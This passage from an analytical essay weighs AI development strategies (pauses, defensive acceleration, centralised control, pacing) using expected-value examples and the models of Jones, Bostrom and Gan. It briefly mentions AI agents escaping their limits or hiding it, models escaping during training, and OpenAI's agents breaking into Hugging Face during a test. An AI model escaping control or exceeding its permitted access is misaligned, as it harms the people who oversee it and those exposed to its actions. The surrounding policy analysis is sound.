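On balance, these cases support part of wolajacy's claim. A halt can destroy skills and supply chains, and the damage grows with time. But AI companies could preserve model weights and published research at little expense, and they would still have customers for existing models. This demand is the main difference from nuclear power in the 1970s. An open-ended worldwide ban would be much more likely to last than a halt with clear conditions for ending it.

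Investment could also fall without a pause. *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*, an Indian Express opinion piece on the fall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that current and incoming governors in nine states have promised or imposed halts on new data centres, affecting 41% of planned American capacity. It argues that a crash would leave useful equipment behind, as the dot-com crash left cheap fibre-optic cable. The comparison works better for buildings and power connections than for chips, which become outdated within a few years.

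A pause could also be designed to let the industry keep operating. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a halt of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Manufacturers and cloud companies would still have something to sell, which partly addresses the worry about momentum. But switching production would make the pause slow to lift as well as hard to break, because factories would first have to return to making training chips. Governments would be accepting a longer delay if the pause proved to be a mistake, in return for more confidence that nobody was cheating.

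### Signs that might come in time

The worst possible error differs from strategy to strategy. A warning sign helps only if someone outside the responsible organisation can see it and has the power to act on it.

| Strategy | Worst irreversible error | Sign that might reveal it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked development | Competing companies build a superintelligence that nobody can control | AI agents escape their limits more often, or hide it better, while companies shorten their tests |
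| Defensive acceleration | Developers publish a model that enables attacks no defence can stop, or a superintelligence defeats every defence | Closed models gain a dangerous skill while the matching protection is still further away than the adaptation buffer |
| Pause | The halt never ends, or its enforcers make their own power permanent | Reviews pass without a decision, the conditions for ending the halt keep getting stricter, or enforcers exempt themselves |
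| Centralised control | A small group uses loyal AI to rule indefinitely, or the central project loses control of its own AI | Leaders shut out inspectors, postpone elections or replace officials who could refuse orders with AI |
| Pacing | Limits prove too loose, and developers lose control between two checkpoints | A model that passed its checks later shows abilities or behaviour that the testers missed |

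## Weighing the strategies against one another

A warning sign is useful only if people can still change course when they see it. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until people know more, matters most when one of the choices is irreversible, as building a superintelligence might be.

### When waiting pays

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer can build a superintelligence now, with a 20% chance of a failure that nobody can reverse. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, building now is worth 0.80 on average. Waiting costs 2% of the value, because the benefits arrive later, but it gives researchers time to cut the risk to 10%. With probability *q*, however, a rival builds first and runs a 30% risk. If the rival's success is worth as much as the developer's own, waiting is worth

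0.98 × (0.9 − 0.2*q*).

This is more than 0.80 as long as *q* is below about 42%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Waiting costs 5% of the value, not 2% | 29% |
| Waiting cuts the risk only to 15% | 22% |
| The rival runs a 50% risk, not 30% | 21% |
| The rival runs a 20% risk | 84% |
| The rival's success is worth only half as much | 15% |

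As the last row shows, two people can agree about every technical risk and still disagree about waiting if one cares much more about who wins. *q* depends on how long the wait is compared with the developer's lead. A two-month wait is fairly safe with a six-month lead, but a two-year wait is not unless the rival waits too. A treaty would help mainly by lowering *q*. If *q* is 60%, waiting is worth 0.76 and the developer should build now, but a treaty that lowers *q* to 20% raises the value of waiting to 0.84.

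So far, waiting has been worthwhile only because research makes the system safer, but waiting can also have option value. Suppose there is no rival and research does not reduce the risk, but the 20% is the average of two equally likely cases, 5% if alignment is easy and 35% if it is hard. By waiting, the developer learns which case is true. The developer could also build a more limited AI that carries no such risk and is worth 0.75. Without further information, the full system is the better choice, at 0.80. After waiting, the developer can build the full system if alignment is easy and the limited one if it is hard. This is worth 0.85 on average, or 0.83 after subtracting the loss from delay.

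If the developer would build the full system regardless of what it learned, waiting would be worth only 0.78. A company that has to keep up with its competitors may be in that position, in which case a pause would gain it little unless the pause also made the system safer.

### How much risk growth could justify

Andreessen would put the loss from delay at far more than 2%. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger the benefits of AI could justify. In the first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI.

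In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while the AI adds 10%, so continuing is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times annual consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

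How soon this happens depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, but if γ is 2 or more, well-being has a fixed ceiling.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
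| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

A yearly risk of 2% is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up". A difference in risk that nobody can measure can therefore change the best policy from running the AI for 40 years to never running it.

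His second model treats the danger as a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts AI, and includes the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
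|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter far more than wealth in the lower two rows. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes a life worth a third more, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk. If catastrophe meant extinction, Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance would be barely acceptable with longer lives and far too high without them. Irving's 50% would be too high in both cases.

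This benefit counts in favour of superintelligence only if people couldn't get it more safely. MIRI's treaty would let specialised medical AI continue. If such AI could halve the death rate by itself, superintelligence would add only wealth. By Jones's formula, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would then be about 6% instead of 30%.

The effect of giving the future more weight depends on whether people live longer. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because more is at stake, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they lengthen. The rise to 91% depends on a fixed birth rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

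Jones notes that he leaves out spending on safety, which could make it best to delay AI until the risk has fallen. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people consider extinction much worse. The model does not include a rival either. Houlden (2024) extends the model to allow pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version some pause is the best choice in certain cases.

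### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Jones compares AI with a world in which nothing else threatens humanity, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. (Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to win the AI race.) New technology can reduce existing dangers directly. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve.

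They distinguish state risk, which is present for as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 1% a year until it completes 20 years' worth of research, and the final invention carries a one-off transition risk of 5%. The total risk is 22%. If people do the same research in ten years, the total falls to 14%, because the state risk lasts half as long and the transition risk is unchanged. But if haste triples the transition risk to 15%, the total is 23%, slightly worse than on the slower path.

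Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accept that faster experimentation can raise transition risk in this way. The safest rate of growth may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Goff (2025) adds that acceleration may raise short-term risk even if it lowers total risk.

This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a pause in frontier AI. An earlier version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technology equally. A race to superintelligence speeds up one dangerous technology far more than the protection against it. A short pause also adds little state risk. If existing dangers carry a risk of 0.2% a year, a five-year pause adds about one percentage point, so the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

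The Kuznets curve also requires someone who can turn wealth into safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent this. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly argues that fear of a rival can drive dangerous spending however rich a country is. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the first version of the model, from 2020, assumes that consumption creates the risk, when the most worrying risks more plausibly come from technology. If so, the model gives little reason to expect risk to fall as people get richer.

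### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to people's own lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive today, who would live another 40 years on average without it. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

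(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. If safety research lowers the risk while people wait, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

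| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done, and usually short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The acceptable risk at launch can still be large. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the launch should come once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of waiting would save about as many people by making AI safer as would die of ordinary causes during that year.

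Bostrom then considers what happens if the speed of safety research changes over time. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. The best plan is then often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

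Tests during this late pause have option value. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same, a system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a 20% risk and less than 1% for an 80% risk. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom also says that they help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

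*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, for whom extinction would be the main concern. Nick Bostrom writes in the forum version that he had planned to analyse their perspective too, and he says in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that counting only existing people isn't the view he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

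The best launch date differs even among people alive today, because the old and the ill gain more from an early launch than healthy young people do. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. It therefore matters who decides, since a few elderly leaders might reasonably choose a date much too early for everyone else.

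The most serious problem for the late pause is that a system may become dangerous before it is launched. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a system can escape while researchers are studying it, developing it faster brings that danger sooner. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, but his models assume one for simplicity.

### Safety research first or last

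In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines an early pause. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1% and to delay no new capability by more than 12 months. The scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

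Without new protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all of the company's compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company would have 30 months to do this and develop the models. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

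One policy that can keep them is to spend all compute on safety first and then repeat the development path the company would have followed at full speed. This is possible because the company's compute quadruples each year. If it starts a year late, research that would have taken half its compute a year earlier takes an eighth, and it can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% of it over five years.

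Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's inputs come from forecasters' judgements. Gan also treats the rival only as a fixed deadline, although a real rival might speed up or agree to slow down. But the paper identifies a trade-off between pausing early and pausing late. Late research may be more productive because researchers can study better models, but it can't protect anyone from the models that came before it. If dangerous models are already close, safety work has to begin sooner than Bostrom's plan suggests.

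### Rankings of whole strategies

Researchers have also ranked whole strategies, which specify who would build AI and who would enforce the rules. The main unknowns in one 2024 comparison are how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Its "cooperative development" strategy combines regulation with protective technology, much like a mixture of defensive acceleration and pacing. The alternatives are a national project, run by the United States or a group of allies, and a global moratorium.

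| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | National project, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderately hard | National project or moratorium | Cooperative development with strong oversight, or a national project | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

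When time is short, the ranking of the strategies depends on how hard alignment is. If nobody can control the AI, it makes no difference who builds it first, so a national project serves no purpose. If alignment is easy, the main worries are misuse and rival powers, and a national project can deal with those sooner than a treaty can.

The comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts with no preference between them. It also rates a moratorium as the hardest to bring about. METR's findings at Anthropic make the left-hand column more relevant than it was in 2024. The assumption that all three are possible matters most in that column, because governments would have the least time to negotiate.

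MIRI's Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios: an international halt, a US national project, a lightly regulated world, and a world where states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They prefer the halt, mainly because they expect developers to lose control of superintelligence if they build it soon. They give the halt and the lightly regulated world the same rating for the risk of a bad lasting outcome, such as a global dictatorship, so that risk doesn't explain their preference. Someone who thought alignment was likely to succeed could accept their other judgements and still object to the powers a halt would require.

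The AI Futures Project puts Plan A first, but lists several alternatives that might be as good:

- Plan S is a halt of at least a few years, which ends when some condition is met, such as progress in alignment or a reliable lie detector.
- A domestic version of Plan A starts with strict rules in one country and moves to an international deal if others don't follow.
- An arms-control agreement limits how many AI chips each country owns or acquires.
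- An international laboratory, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, develops frontier AI while all other projects stay well behind.

*Comparing Possible Plans*, the supplement to *AI 2040*, has a separate group for plans it considers clearly worse, though some may be easier to carry out. *AI 2040* rejects an uncontrolled race, arguing that the winner probably wouldn't slow down voluntarily and that even obedient superintelligence would give a tiny group too much power. The second objection would apply even if alignment were easy, so *AI 2040* disagrees with those who would accept a national project in that case.

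The choice between Plan A and Plan S is closer. A halt avoids the danger of building more capable systems, but it makes a secret project a greater threat. A hidden site with 100,000 chips might gain a large lead over a world that had dismantled its AI industry, but a much smaller one over dozens of companies that were still improving their models.

All these rankings depend on judgement, and no government has tried most of the plans. The AI Futures Project says that nobody has published a scenario for any rival plan in nearly as much depth as its own scenario for Plan A. Plan A's weaknesses are therefore easier to find than those of its rivals, some of which may look better than they are.

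### Slowing down what, and in which order

The most obvious combination is to slow AI while defences catch up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that putting protective technology first for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI may arrive soon. But the gain depends on which part of AI development slows down.

Suppose frontier models would gain a dangerous skill in month 6 and open-weight models in month 12, giving defenders a six-month buffer. A three-month pause by frontier companies delays the frontier date to month 9. If open-weight developers work independently, their date stays at month 12 and the buffer shrinks to three months. Software makers, who need the new frontier model to find flaws, are then worse off. If open-weight developers mostly follow the leaders, their date moves to month 15, so the buffer stays at six months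 and everyone has three more months to prepare.

In the first case, the pause makes no difference to a respirator factory, because the factory needs time before the skill spreads and doesn't need the new model. For cybersecurity, it may therefore be better to let a company finish a model, give it to defenders and delay its wider release. For biology, delaying the spread of the dangerous skill is more useful. Neither approach protects against a model that might escape during training, a risk that calls for a delay before the training run.

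The order of the strategies also matters, because some are easier to leave than others. A government can turn a licensing system into a pause by making it stricter. A national project is harder to reverse, since it gives rivals a reason to race and makes them less willing to trust a later offer to stop. A government can lift a pause, but if chips and algorithms have kept improving, it has to manage a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Starting with licensing and defence therefore keeps more options open, provided there is enough time to tighten the rules.

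Even people who want only a short, late pause have reason to support work on verification now. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up some of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He admits, though, that leads are now only a few months. A longer pause needs an agreement, and MIRI's draft treaty allows months just for registering computer clusters. States would have to begin this work before the dangerous system was running. But Bostrom shares Carlsmith's worry that pausing too early could turn people against a later pause.

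For the model that finds software flaws, a combined approach might look like this:

1. Outside evaluators test the model before the company uses it widely inside its own systems.
2. The people who maintain important software get access first, along with money to install the repairs.
3. The company waits 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successor.
4. Customers get access, with safeguards, once most of the serious flaws have patches in use.
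5. The company publishes the weights only when the flaws the model can find no longer matter much.

Less capable AI products would continue at market speed throughout. Governments would register large data centres so they could enforce a halt if the successor failed its tests. Andreessen would object to the third step and Buterin to anyone deciding who counts as a defender, but neither would have to accept a single owner of frontier AI. A clear weakness of the sequence is that another developer could publish an equally capable model during the second step, which would give criminals the skill before the repairs are in place.

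### Where the strategies conflict

Open release makes verification harder, because inspectors who watch large data centres can't see a published model running on a few chips elsewhere. A secret project could also start from the published weights of a frontier model instead of training its own on hidden chips. For a pause to last, governments would probably have to restrict the release of the most capable models, which would remove some of the appeal of defensive acceleration.

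They could still allow openness where it does less damage. Developers could publish specialised tools, such as Cisco's models for finding flaws in code, and older general models that add little to what is already available. The permitted level of capability could rise as defences improved. This would satisfy some of Buterin's aims, though the body that set the level would have considerable power.

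Plan A makes all AI research public so that governments can check one another's progress, but this conflicts with good security, which usually means keeping such information from thieves. A commenter on *AI 2040* sees the conflict as a sign of how uncertain the right policy is, and would favour plans that can be changed later. But nobody can make published research secret again. Companies can publish their methods and still protect their weights, though a thief who knows the methods needs less computing power to reproduce the model.

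Plan A also lets companies keep a lot of compute that they are barred from using to advance AI. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use it to race if the agreement collapsed. The alternative is to limit the compute itself. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth as much compute for research, AI's rapid self-improvement would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. A process that would have taken 18 months would then take about nine years, with a range of about five to 12 years.

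Such a limit would be easier to enforce, but it would also take compute away from safety research and medicine. The early pause that Gan describes works because compute keeps growing while the company waits, but that growth is Davidson's main worry. Gan assumes that the company keeps following the rules, while Davidson asks what happens if everyone stops. The case for limiting chips is stronger when governments have less trust that an agreement will last.

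A pause can also conflict with the aim of preventing a concentration of power. Governments may exempt their armed forces, and Bostrom warns that this could move AI work from companies to the military, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. A pause with this exemption would in effect be a national project, even if nobody had chosen one. Preventing this would require giving inspectors access to military data centres, which governments are least willing to open.
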